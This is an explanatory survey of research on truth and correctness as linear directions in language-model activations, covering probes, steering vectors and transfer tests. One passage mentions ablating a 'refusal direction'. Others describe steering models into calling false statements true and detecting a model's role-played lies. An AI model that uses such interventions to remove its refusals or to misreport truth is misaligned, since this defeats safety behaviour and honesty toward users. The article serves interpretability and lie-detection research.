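# Correctness, completeness and coherence as directions in a language model's latent space

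## What does it mean for a property of text to be a direction?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern of change in those numbers. Many researchers who study how these models work internally think that properties a person could name, such as the language of a sentence or the truth of a claim, correspond to directions. If so, a researcher can measure a property in a text with one short calculation, and can push the model's output toward or away from that property by adding a list of numbers to the model's own as it runs. Correctness, completeness and coherence are candidates because they are most of what people want from an answer. Experiments must determine how well each one fits the idea, and researchers have studied correctness far more than the other two.

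A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, from that token and the ones before it. In some of Meta's Llama models, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a space with 4,096 axes. The space of all possible hidden states at a layer is called the latent space, or activation space.

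The dot product of two lists of numbers is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If one list has length one, meaning its squared entries sum to one, the dot product gives the other list's position along it, much as a map reference gives how far north a town is regardless of how far east it is. In this literature, a direction is a list of length one, and "how far along the direction" always means the dot product with that list.

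A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many distinct directions. Eric Drexler's *LLMs and Beyond* (2025) calculates that a space of 4,096 dimensions can hold more than 10²⁰ vectors with no two having a cosine similarity above 0.15. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one, and a value of 0 means they are at right angles. Two random vectors in that space typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero, so even a value of 0.1 between two directions is unlikely to arise by chance.

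A concept can correspond to a region of latent space or to a displacement within it. In the first case, hidden states for text about animals might gather in one region, and a text is about animals if its point lies there. A displacement is a step that is the same wherever one starts. On a map, "in Norway" describes a region, while "fifty kilometres further north" describes a displacement, since one can take that step from Oslo or from Lagos. The classic example of a displacement comes from word vectors, where Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013 that "king" minus "queen" gives roughly the same list of numbers as "man" minus "woman". Such analogies held less reliably in later tests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75 percent of the analogies in one test and under 30 percent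 in a larger one.

If correctness has a simple geometry, it should be a displacement. True sentences about chemistry and true sentences about football have little in common except being true, so we shouldn't expect them to be close together in latent space.

### Correctness, completeness, coherence, and the people who label them

In the narrow sense, an answer is correct if its claims are true, or if the program it contains does what it should. It is complete if it includes everything the request requires, and coherent if a reader can follow it and it doesn't contradict itself. An answer can easily have some of these properties without the others. A list of two of a drug's three known side effects is correct and coherent but incomplete, and a well-told biography of someone who never existed is coherent but incorrect.

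Labelling instructions do not separate correctness, completeness and coherence so neatly, and every direction reflects the labels used to find it. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA in which about 200 annotators scored some 37,000 model responses from 0 to 4 on several attributes. The guidelines define a correct response as one that contains no factual mistakes or inventions and "covers everything required in the instruction", which makes completeness part of correctness. Their definition of coherence also includes avoiding repetition.

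In one of the examples for annotators, the task is to summarise a paragraph about blue light from screens in two sentences. The response only copies the paragraph's opening sentence. Nothing in it is false, but it gets 1 for correctness because it leaves out nearly everything the summary needed. It gets 4 for coherence.

The scores are also correlated with each other. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between correctness and overall helpfulness, and of 0.63 between coherence and helpfulness. Correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity jointly account for 73.0 percent of the variance in helpfulness, but correctness alone accounts for 72.7 percent (0.8525 squared). The other attributes can add so little only if correctness and coherence correlate with each other at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. A direction fitted to these coherence scores will therefore also capture much of correctness.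 The paper also uses "correctness" in more than one sense. To check the correctness of their trained models, Wang and colleagues use TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that scores a model on how much probability it gives to true answers, without regard to completeness.

Truth also differs from correctness. A truth direction separates true from false statements given to the model, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia". A correctness direction separates the model's own correct answers, reasoning steps or programs from its incorrect ones. Finding a truth direction using statements about capitals doesn't guarantee that there is a correctness direction for integrals. A model that has just got a hard integral wrong may have nothing inside it that marks the result as wrong, since whatever could have flagged the error might also have prevented it.

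### The linear representation hypothesis

The general claim behind all this is the linear representation hypothesis: models encode high-level concepts as directions in latent space. Elhage and colleagues popularised it in 2022, and it caught on fast. Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers that use the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. One way to write it down, from *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), treats a hidden state as a plain sum, with one vector for each concept present in the text:

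h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

If hidden states really had this form, adding more of one concept would leave the rest of the sum alone.

In 2024, Lewis Smith distinguished a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. The strong version says that every feature a network uses is a direction. It is probably false, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version says that some features are directions. Almost nothing could refute it because, as Lee and colleagues point out, any counterexample can be dismissed as not one of the "some". They propose asking about one feature at a time, in a named model, at a named layer, on a named set of texts, rather than asking whether the hypothesis is true. They also insist on separating the claim that a linear calculation can recover the feature from the hidden state from the claim that the model itself uses that part of the hidden state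 to produce its output. Papers often conflate these claims, although the first can be true when the second is false.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give a formal treatment in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They noticed that people used "linear" to mean at least three things: that the differences between paired words all point the same way, that a linear formula can measure the concept, or that adding a vector changes the concept and nothing else. They show how these meanings connect.

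They start from counterfactual pairs, which are outputs that differ in one concept only: "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman". At its last step, a language model gives each possible next word y a probability

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where λ(x) is the final hidden state for the text x so far and γ(y) is a vector that the model stores for the word y. Compare two words, and everything that does not depend on the word cancels:

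log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

Suppose that the differences for all such pairs point in one common direction, γ_W, where W stands for the concept male-to-female. Then the right-hand side is a positive constant times λ(x) · γ_W, so the model's odds of choosing the female word are a linear measurement of the hidden state along γ_W. This connects γ_W to probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier, usually linear, to predict a property from hidden states. Unlike a direction from counterfactual pairs, a trained probe can also pick up other properties that correlate with the one it is meant to predict, which will matter for correctness. For example, if French text in the training data were mostly about men, a probe for French would also learn to use signs of maleness.

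Steering requires a second direction, λ_W. Park and colleagues define it from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", that change the odds of the target concept but not of any independent concept. They prove that λ_W · γ_W is positive, and that λ_W · γ_Z is zero for any concept Z that can vary independently of W, such as capitalisation. It follows from the formula above that adding a positive multiple of λ_W to the hidden state raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king".

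The vector γ_W, which measures a concept, need not be the same as λ_W, which steers it. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix and every hidden state by the matching inverse can change the angles between word vectors while leaving the model's text exactly the same, so training does not fix those angles. Park and colleagues therefore choose a dot product, the causal inner product, under which independent concepts are at right angles. It also converts one direction into the other: λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. The ordinary dot product still often works tolerably. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, attribute this to gradient descent, the procedure that trains the model. In their analysis, it tends to place independent concepts almost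 at right angles even though it isn't explicitly designed to.

The experiments used LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, counterfactual pairs lined up with their common direction much better than random word pairs did. The French-to-Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male-to-female direction, as expected, did not. In a steering example, the model's most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". Adding a small multiple of the male-to-female vector made "Queen" the most likely, and adding three times as much moved "king" out of the top five.

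These theorems support a correctness direction less than their frequent citation suggests, so the case for one has to rest on experiments. The theorems cover only the final layer, and only concepts that can be flipped by swapping one word. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) names the reliance on single-token pairs and binary concepts as the main limits of such work. The word-pair requirement nearly rules out applying the theorems to correctness. Swapping "Rome" for "Paris" corrects an answer about France and ruins one about Italy, so the difference between those two word vectors points toward correctness in one case and away from it in the other. The words "true" and "false" would make a proper pair, but only for a model that has been asked to judge a statement. The experiments that find the cleanest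 directions also mostly find them in the middle layers, where the theorems do not apply. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six behaviours, including truthfulness and hallucination, in which probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of 28, and they list the reason as an open problem.

### How to find a direction and what to do with it

The simplest recipe is the difference in means. Collect hidden states from texts with the property and from texts without it, average each group, and subtract:

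v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

The other common recipe is logistic regression, which fits a weight vector w and a number b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

comes as close as possible to the labels. Here σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, which makes p a probability. The classifier answers "yes" when w · h + b is above zero, so b sets the threshold. The two recipes can give quite different vectors from the same data. Difference in means looks only at the centres of the two groups. Logistic regression also takes account of how the points scatter, and it will use any clue that helps it predict the label, whether or not the clue has anything to do with the property.

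To steer, one adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state while the model is generating:

h′ = h + αv

If v has length one, adding αv moves the hidden state by exactly α along v, and a negative α moves it in the opposite direction. Adding a vector usually also changes the hidden state's length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares six ways of steering that differ partly in whether they restore the original length.

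One can also remove a direction altogether by projection. With v of length one,

h′ = h − (h · v) v

After this step every hidden state has position zero along v, and no later layer can tell two texts apart by it.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that these operations don't all concern one object, though papers often treat them as if they did. Rescaling or shearing the latent space changes a displacement and a probe's weight vector by different rules, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same size. Their example is well-known work by Arditi and colleagues on a "refusal direction", the direction behind a model's refusal of harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues added a difference-in-means vector at its original length, and separately scaled it to length one and projected it out. Both interventions worked, but only the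 effect of adding depends on the vector's length and sign, so the success of one supports the other less than it seems to.

### A worked example

Take a toy latent space with three axes and two topics, A and B, with one true and one false statement on each.

| Statement | Hidden state | Position along (0, 1, 0) | Verdict with threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, true | (5, 1, 0) | 1 | true |
| A, false | (5, −1, 0) | −1 | false |
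| B, true | (−3, 4, 2) | 4 | true |
| B, false | (−3, 2, 2) | 2 | true (wrong) |

Truth here is the displacement from the false statement to the true one on the same topic. For both topics that displacement is (0, 2, 0), which gives the direction (0, 1, 0) when scaled to length one. The true statements do not form a cluster, because the true statement on topic A lies 2 units from the false one on that topic but nearly 9 units from the true one on topic B.

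A researcher who has only seen topic A would sensibly put the threshold at 0, halfway between 1 and −1. This threshold fails on topic B, where both statements are classified as true because the whole topic sits 3 units further along the direction. The direction itself is still right, since it puts the true statement above the false one.

The usual score for a ranking is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a perfectly reversed one gives 0. In the example, AUROC is 1 within each topic. Pooling the topics lowers it to 0.75, because the false statement on B scores higher than the true one on A. With A's threshold, accuracy on topic B is 50 percent, which is chance level.

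Steering doesn't need a threshold, which could be set wrongly. Adding (0, 2, 0) to either false statement gives exactly the true statement on the same topic. Projection removes the difference between true and false, taking both statements on topic A to (5, 0, 0) and both on topic B to (−3, 0, 2).

A probe trained on both topics at once can classify statements better than the shared direction. The weights w = (3/8, 1, 0) with b = −15/8 give +1 for each true statement and −1 for each false one. They use the first axis, which carries the topic, to correct for topic B's higher baseline score. However, w is slightly worse for steering than the shared direction, because adding it also pushes the text along the topic axis.

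Badly chosen data do far more damage. Suppose all the true examples come from topic A and all the false ones from topic B. The difference in means is then (5, 1, 0) − (−3, 2, 2) = (8, −1, −2), which mostly reflects topic. This direction separates the training data perfectly. Within each topic, though, the false statement scores higher than the true one (41 against 39 in topic A, −30 against −32 in topic B), so the AUROC within each topic is 0.

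### What a direction has to survive

Researchers score a direction on held-out examples because its accuracy on the examples used to fit it is no evidence that it captures the property. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can separate almost any 4,000 points under any labels, even random ones. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang added a stricter check called the control task, in which the same probe is trained on arbitrary labels. If its accuracy on those labels is close to its accuracy on the real ones, the probe's own capacity may explain its success.

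Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training data, and the misleading direction (8, −1, −2) would pass on them. A harder test is transfer, or how well a direction from one kind of text works on another. The result can depend on whether one looks at the ranking or at the threshold. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports the toy example's failure in a real model. The paper fits a direction that detects compliance in each of 20 domains and tries it on all the others. Average AUROC falls only slightly, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. But a threshold that gives 5 percent false alarms in the original domain gives 7 percent in the typical new domain, and 26 percent or more in the worst twentieth of cases. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) finds much the same on factual questions with "unknown"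 among the options. Good ranking within a scenario did not ensure a usable threshold, and resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost accuracy without changing the probe's weights. A high AUROC on new material is therefore good evidence for a shared direction, but the detector may still need a new threshold to work there.

Neither test shows that the model uses the direction. Showing that requires intervening on the direction and comparing the effect with that of random directions of the same length, because a large enough push in any direction will change the output. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) ran this control on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Steering with a "secure code" direction modestly raised the model's score on a combined measure of working and secure code, from 49.7 to 52.9 percent, while steering with five random vectors of the same length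 gave 49.0 percent.

Random directions can score close to meaningful ones when the experimenter tunes the settings. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors for particular languages scored 65.87 on multilingual mathematics problems, against 62.43 for random vectors of the same length. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the advantage was only 0.19 to 1.29 points. According to the paper, searching over layers, strengths and token positions can partly adapt even a random vector to the task. If an experiment compares a tuned direction only with the unsteered model, some of the gain may therefore come from the tuning.

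## Do models separate true statements from false ones along a direction?

They do for short factual statements. In models from several companies, one direction ranks true statements above false ones, even on topics not used to find it. Researchers missed it at first because a direction fitted only to affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France", fails on statements containing "not".

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) describes an early study of this question, published by Azaria and Mitchell in 2023. They fed a model true and false statements one at a time, recorded a hidden state for each, and trained a small neural network to predict from it whether the statement was true. The network did this accurately, which suggested that hidden states carry information about truth. But a network with several layers can draw curved boundaries, so its accuracy didn't show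 whether true and false statements separate along a direction.

### Cities, Spanish words and numbers

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied this question in the Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wanted statements about facts the models had almost certainly learned, so that missing knowledge couldn't explain a failed probe. One set has 1,496 statements that place a city in a country, and another has 354 that translate a Spanish word. Two more, larger_than and smaller_than, each have 1,980 comparisons between numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They made further sets by inserting "not", or by joining two city statements with "and" or "or".

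Each false city statement names a wrong country, drawn in proportion to how often that country appears in the true statements. Without this step, sentences ending in "China" might have been true more often than others, and a probe could have learned that pattern instead of truth.

A sentence produces a hidden state for every token at every layer, so they first had to find which ones might encode truth. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and then the same prompt with Toronto instead of Chicago. They copied hidden states one at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how much likelier "TRUE" became. Copying had an effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including its full stop), and at the end of the whole prompt. The hidden states at the name probably just encode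 which city it is, and those at the end of the prompt encode the answer the model is about to give. The hidden states at the end of the statement are therefore the most likely to encode whether it is true, and the later experiments use those.

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which points vary most, without using any labels. On the paper's companion page, Marks and Tegmark use the top two directions to plot 5,120-dimensional points in two dimensions. True statements separate clearly from false ones in the plots for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. The design of the data helps, because the sentences within each set differ in little except truth. In some of the messier datasets that Marks and Tegmark borrowed from other researchers, the top components mostly reflected other things, such as sentence structure.

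True and false statements in different sets often separated along the same direction, but not always. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for city statements was roughly perpendicular to the direction for their negations, and "larger" and "smaller" statements separated in opposite directions. In the 70-billion-parameter model, "larger" and "smaller" statements separated in the same direction. The 7-billion-parameter model grouped these statements only by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

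In the paper's first version, Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations for this mixture:

- The model has no truth direction, only directions for things that accompany truth, such as the association between a city and its country.
- The model has a separate truth direction for each kind of statement.
- The model has a general truth direction, plus other directions that agree with truth in one set and oppose it in another.

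Their experiments favoured a general direction with misleading companions, though they said that some uncertainty remained.

### Transfer, and text that is merely likely

If there is a general truth direction, a probe should work on kinds of statement it wasn't trained on. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on the two sets of number comparisons and tested them on the Spanish translations. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, accuracy was above 95 percent whether the probes were trained with logistic regression, difference in means, or a search that uses no truth labels. A probe can't learn Spanish vocabulary from number comparisons, so it must have picked up something that both kinds of statement share.

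A direction that separates true statements from false ones could instead be tracking probability. Language models are trained to predict text, and true sentences are often more predictable than false ones. As a control, Marks and Tegmark built a "likely" dataset of 10,000 nonfactual passages, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained on this dataset did well on the Spanish translations, where a statement's truth and its log probability have a correlation of 0.95.

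Truth and probability diverge in negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives the highest probability of any country to "France", so the probable sentence is false. The correlation between truth and log probability is −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. On datasets like these, the probes trained on likely text did worse than chance. Probes trained on city statements and their negations did well on negated translations, so they can't have been measuring probability alone.

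### What the wording gives away

A probe can also succeed because the label is already visible in the sentence. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked for this in October 2026 by training classifiers on the text of the statements alone. These classifiers use counts of short runs of characters and words, with no language model involved. Their accuracy is the floor, and a probe's score matters only so far as it exceeds it:

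share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is near chance within most of the sets, but it is 0.97 to 0.99 within larger_than and within smaller_than. The numbers in these two sets run from fifty-one to ninety-nine, so a "larger" statement that ends in "than fifty-two" is almost always true whatever number it starts with. A probe's score of 99 percent within one of these sets therefore provides almost no information about the language model.

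The transfer results hold up much better. Garg trained the wording-only classifier on both number sets and tested it on Spanish translations, where its accuracy was 0.49, against 0.97 for the published probes. The probes thus closed 94 percent of the gap between the classifier's accuracy and perfect accuracy. When the training data were city statements and their negations and the test data were negated translations, the classifier scored 0.50 and the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99.

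When a classifier is transferred from larger_than to smaller_than, the cues in the wording should reverse. A statement that ends in "than fifty-two" is almost always true in the first set and almost always false in the second. A classifier that had learned only such cues from "larger" statements should therefore get most "smaller" statements wrong and do worse than guessing. This fits Marks and Tegmark's result for the 13-billion model, where the two sets separated in opposite directions. That model may simply have encoded whether the first number was bigger. In the first version of their paper, probes trained on "larger" statements also generalised poorly to "smaller" ones. The direction that the two sets share in the 70-billion model cannot come from a cue that reverses between them.

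Garg's baseline, which counts character sequences, rules out phrasing and spelling as explanations for the transfer results, but it leaves open explanations other than truth. For example, a probe could be detecting the association between Paris and France, which a language model can represent but character counts can't.

### Adding the vector changes the verdict

Marks and Tegmark tested whether the models use these directions by shifting hidden states along them. They showed a model two labelled statements about Spanish words, then a new one, and asked for its label. If the new statement was false, they added a truth vector to the hidden states at the end of the statement. If it was true, they subtracted the vector. Most of the vectors came from statements about other subjects.

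With D standing for the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), they measured the effect on false statements as

effect = (D after adding the vector − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

and the effect on true statements in the corresponding way. A value of 0 means that the vector changed nothing. At 1, the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does real true statements. These are some of the results from the revised paper of 2024:

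| Source of the vector | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
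| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

A vector derived from sentences about cities can almost fully reverse a model's true-or-false classifications of statements about Spanish vocabulary. In the first version of their paper, Marks and Tegmark report that subtracting the vector from true statements in the original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model moved the average prediction from "TRUE" with probability 77 percent to "FALSE" with probability 92 percent.

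In the row for likely text, the difference-in-means vector has an effect of 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model. That is close to the effect of several truth vectors, even though the corresponding probe is poor at telling true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability almost coincide for Spanish translations. If so, the experiment can't fully distinguish a truth vector from a probability vector. Running it on negated statements would have been more informative.

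They also conclude that difference in means finds directions that influence the output more than those from logistic regression, based on seven of eight comparisons. Some of that advantage may come from vector length. They scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe score as the average true one. A logistic-regression vector at an angle φ to the difference in means is therefore only cos φ times as long. Adding a shorter vector in an equally good direction would usually have less effect.

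### Why "not" breaks a truth probe

Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on statements with "not" inserted, and it failed. They concluded that the classifier had learned something that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

Bürger and colleagues explain the failure with two vectors. They fitted Llama-3-8B's hidden states at layer 12 with the formula

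h ≈ m + τg + τsp

Here m is the average hidden state for the set the statement comes from. τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vectors g and p are not rescaled, and their lengths matter.

| Statement | τ | s | Displacement from m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | g + p |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −g − p |
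| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | g − p |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −g + p |

The vector g always points from false to true. The sign of p's contribution depends on whether the sentence would be true without "not", so "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" get the same sign. This makes p look much like the association between a city and its country that Marks and Tegmark had suspected.

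Now take a difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements only. The average true statement minus the average false one is 2(g + p), so the probe points along g + p. For negated statements, the step from false to true is 2(g − p). The probe's score changes over that step by

2(g − p) · (g + p) = 2(|g|² − |p|²)

The cross terms cancel, so the result depends only on the lengths of the two vectors, not on the angle between them. If g is longer, the probe still ranks true negated statements above false ones. If the lengths are equal, the probe can't separate them. If p is longer, the probe ranks the false ones above the true ones.

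For example, if g = (1, 0) and p = (0, 2), the probe points along (1, 2). True affirmative statements score 5 and false ones score −5. The order reverses for negated statements, where a true one lies at (1, −2) and scores −3, while a false one lies at (−1, 2) and scores 3.

In Llama-3-8B, the affirmative direction mostly fails to separate true negated statements from false ones, rather than reversing their order, as one would expect if g and p had similar lengths there. When the lengths are equal, (g + p) · (g − p) = 0, so the affirmative and negated directions are at right angles, as Marks and Tegmark found in Llama-2. They also found that, through the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the two directions start out opposite, then become perpendicular, and finally align. In terms of the formula, p is longer than g in the early layers and shorter in the later ones. The model seems to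 encode first whether Paris and France go together, and only later how "not" changes the claim.

The remedy is to use equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. The difference in means is then the average of 2(g + p) and 2(g − p), which is 2g, so p drops out. Marks and Tegmark had already found that adding negated city statements to the training data improved probes, especially on negated translations.

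A single topic can't test the formula, because it has only two steps from false to true, one for affirmative and one for negated statements, and some g and p will always reproduce their averages exactly. To check whether the same two vectors work on other topics, Bürger and colleagues left out one of six topics at a time, fitted g and p on the rest, and tested them on the missing one. The AUROC along g was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along p, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, which means the order of true and false was almost perfectly reversed.

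They then looked for further truth directions by adding statements with "and" and "or", and statements in German. After they averaged out variation unrelated to truth, two principal components accounted for most of the remaining variation, and the new statements did not add a clear third component. But these two components make up only about 10 percent of the variance in the raw hidden states, even though the sentences were chosen to differ mainly in truth.

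Removing both g and p by projection did not stop a new probe from separating true from false city statements, but the probe's direction did not work on other topics. Each topic evidently has its own features that accompany truth, and a probe trained on one topic may rely on those without using g.

True statements separate from false ones along g whether they are affirmative or negated, but the two kinds need slightly different thresholds, a problem like the one in the toy example with topics A and B. Bürger and colleagues built a detector that also measures whether a statement is negated and adjusts for it. On topics left out of training, it was no better than logistic regression trained on both kinds of statement (93.9 against 94.6 percent accuracy).

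The detector did better on lies that Llama-3-8B told in role-play, for instance as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. One of the researchers sorted 104 replies by hand into clear lies and clear truths. On these, the detector's accuracy was 93.8 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for difference in means and 79 percent for logistic regression. This is a small test on one model, but none of the probes was trained on anything like a conversation.

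The two-vector pattern also appeared in Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and two Gemma models, the larger with 27 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues did not test whether changing g or p during generation changes what a model writes, so the causal evidence in this line of work comes mainly from Marks and Tegmark's intervention.

### Why training might produce a truth direction

During its initial training, a language model learns only to predict the next token, and nobody tells it which sentences are true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains why it might still encode truth by proposing that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to claim that the Earth is flat. A model can therefore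 predict the rest of a text better if it keeps track of whether the text so far has been true.

They looked for this clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1 percent of the events were certainly false. The chance that two events from one article were both false was 0.0009, roughly twice the 0.00044 expected if falsehoods were independent. This is weaker evidence that false claims cluster than it seems, because in this kind of annotation an event is false when the text presents it as not having happened. An accurate report of a cancelled strike therefore counts as a falsehood.

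The toy model makes a stronger case, because it shows that such clustering is enough. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Once the model has memorised the facts, knowing which case it is in lowers its average loss on the last token by

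H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits, when the number of possible attributes is very large. The saving is a full bit at ρ = 0.5 but only about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, so in mostly true text the incentive is small.

A single-layer transformer can detect by cancellation whether a statement is true. When it reads "France", it adds Paris, the attribute it has memorised for France. When it reads the stated attribute, it subtracts that attribute. The two cancel if the text gave Paris, but "Paris minus Rome" is left over if it gave Rome. The model does the same with the subjects, subtracting France and adding Italy, the subject that belongs with Rome. In the simplest version, where all terms have length one and are at right angles to each other, the leftover is zero for a true statement and has length 2 for a false one.

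At this stage the hidden states for true and false statements differ in length, which a linear probe cannot detect. The transformer's normalisation step makes the difference linearly detectable by rescaling every hidden state to a standard length, here 1. Suppose the rest of the hidden state has length 1 and is at right angles to the leftover. After a true statement the leftover is zero, so rescaling leaves the rest at 1. After a false one the leftover has length 2, so the total length is √5 and rescaling shrinks the rest to about 0.45. Any component that all the sentences share is then larger after true statements than after false ones, which gives a truth direction. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this model no linear separation exists at the stated attribute without normalisation. Rescaling also makes the prediction of the next attribute more confident after a true statement, so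 the model benefits from it directly.

When all parts of such a model were trained with ρ = 0.99 and 512 subjects, it learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, the model memorised the facts and gave the correct second attribute with near certainty, even after a false first statement. A linear probe could not separate true statements from false ones until around batch 7,500, after about a million examples. Around then, the model also became less confident of the correct attribute after a false statement. A higher share of true examples delayed this second phase, but it still occurred at ρ = 0.999. It never occurred without false examples, as one would expect if the direction serves to distinguish reliable from unreliable text.

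Small transformers trained on natural-language facts went through the same two phases. But Ravfogel and colleagues trained each one on only one kind of fact, such as where people work. So the experiment doesn't yet explain why the truth direction in large models carries over between kinds of fact, which is its most striking property.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested a full-sized pretrained model, Llama-3-8B, on statements about which language a person speaks. The model gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false statements than after two true ones. Adding a multiple of the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again, even with the false statements still in place. The model thus responds to the reliability of earlier text, and the truth direction affects that response. Neither result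 shows that the direction arose by cancellation, and they call their toy model a proof of concept that probably differs from what happens in real models.

If something like this mechanism is at work, "true" means "agrees with what the model has memorised". In the toy model, the true attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject in training, so a widespread misconception would count as true. Similarly, a model that had memorised the wrong capital would place the wrong statement on the true side. Marks and Tegmark likewise note that their simple statements can't distinguish truth from what is commonly believed. Such a direction could reveal that a model's output contradicts what it has memorised, but it would miss errors that come from what it has memorised.

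## How far does a truth direction carry over to new material?

A direction fitted to short factual statements also ranks true statements above false ones in exam questions with answers attached and in short conversations. It often fails when a model agrees with a mistaken user, when a statement takes several steps to check, or when the conversation has put the model in a role. Later tests support the title of Bürger and colleagues' paper, *Truth is Universal*, only for simple material. Researchers still disagree about whether the failures show that models have many separate truth directions or that simple training data don't reveal a general one.

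### From statements to questions and answers

In some models, a truth direction learned from affirmative statements does not carry over to their negations. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about one topic and tested them on the negated versions, which rest on the same facts. They counted an AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on none of six topics in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, on four in the 13-billion Llama-2 and 8-billion Llama-3.1 models, on five in the 70-billion Llama-3.1 model, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version.

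In the two-vector formula of Bürger and colleagues, an AUROC above 0.5 here means roughly that g, which always points from false to true, is longer than p, which reverses when a statement contains "not". So g seems to become longer than p in more capable models, at least at the one layer per model that Bao and colleagues tested. A comment on *How well do truth probes generalise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar trend with model size in Marks and Tegmark's work on Llama-2. But a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would exceed the 0.5 threshold and still be nearly useless.

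Bao and colleagues also checked whether a probe could create a truth direction by itself. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model random weights and trained probes on its hidden states for statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the separation comes from the model's training.

In that 8-billion-parameter model, probes trained on single statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and". They worked on pairs joined by "or" too, though less well on some topics. They also carried over to the trivia questions in TriviaQA and to MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. On MMLU they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself, perhaps because simple statements differ in little except truth. When the prompt began with five solved examples, the probes did about as well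 when the last three were wrong as when all five were right, so they were evidently responding to the final question and answer rather than to the overall accuracy of the prompt.

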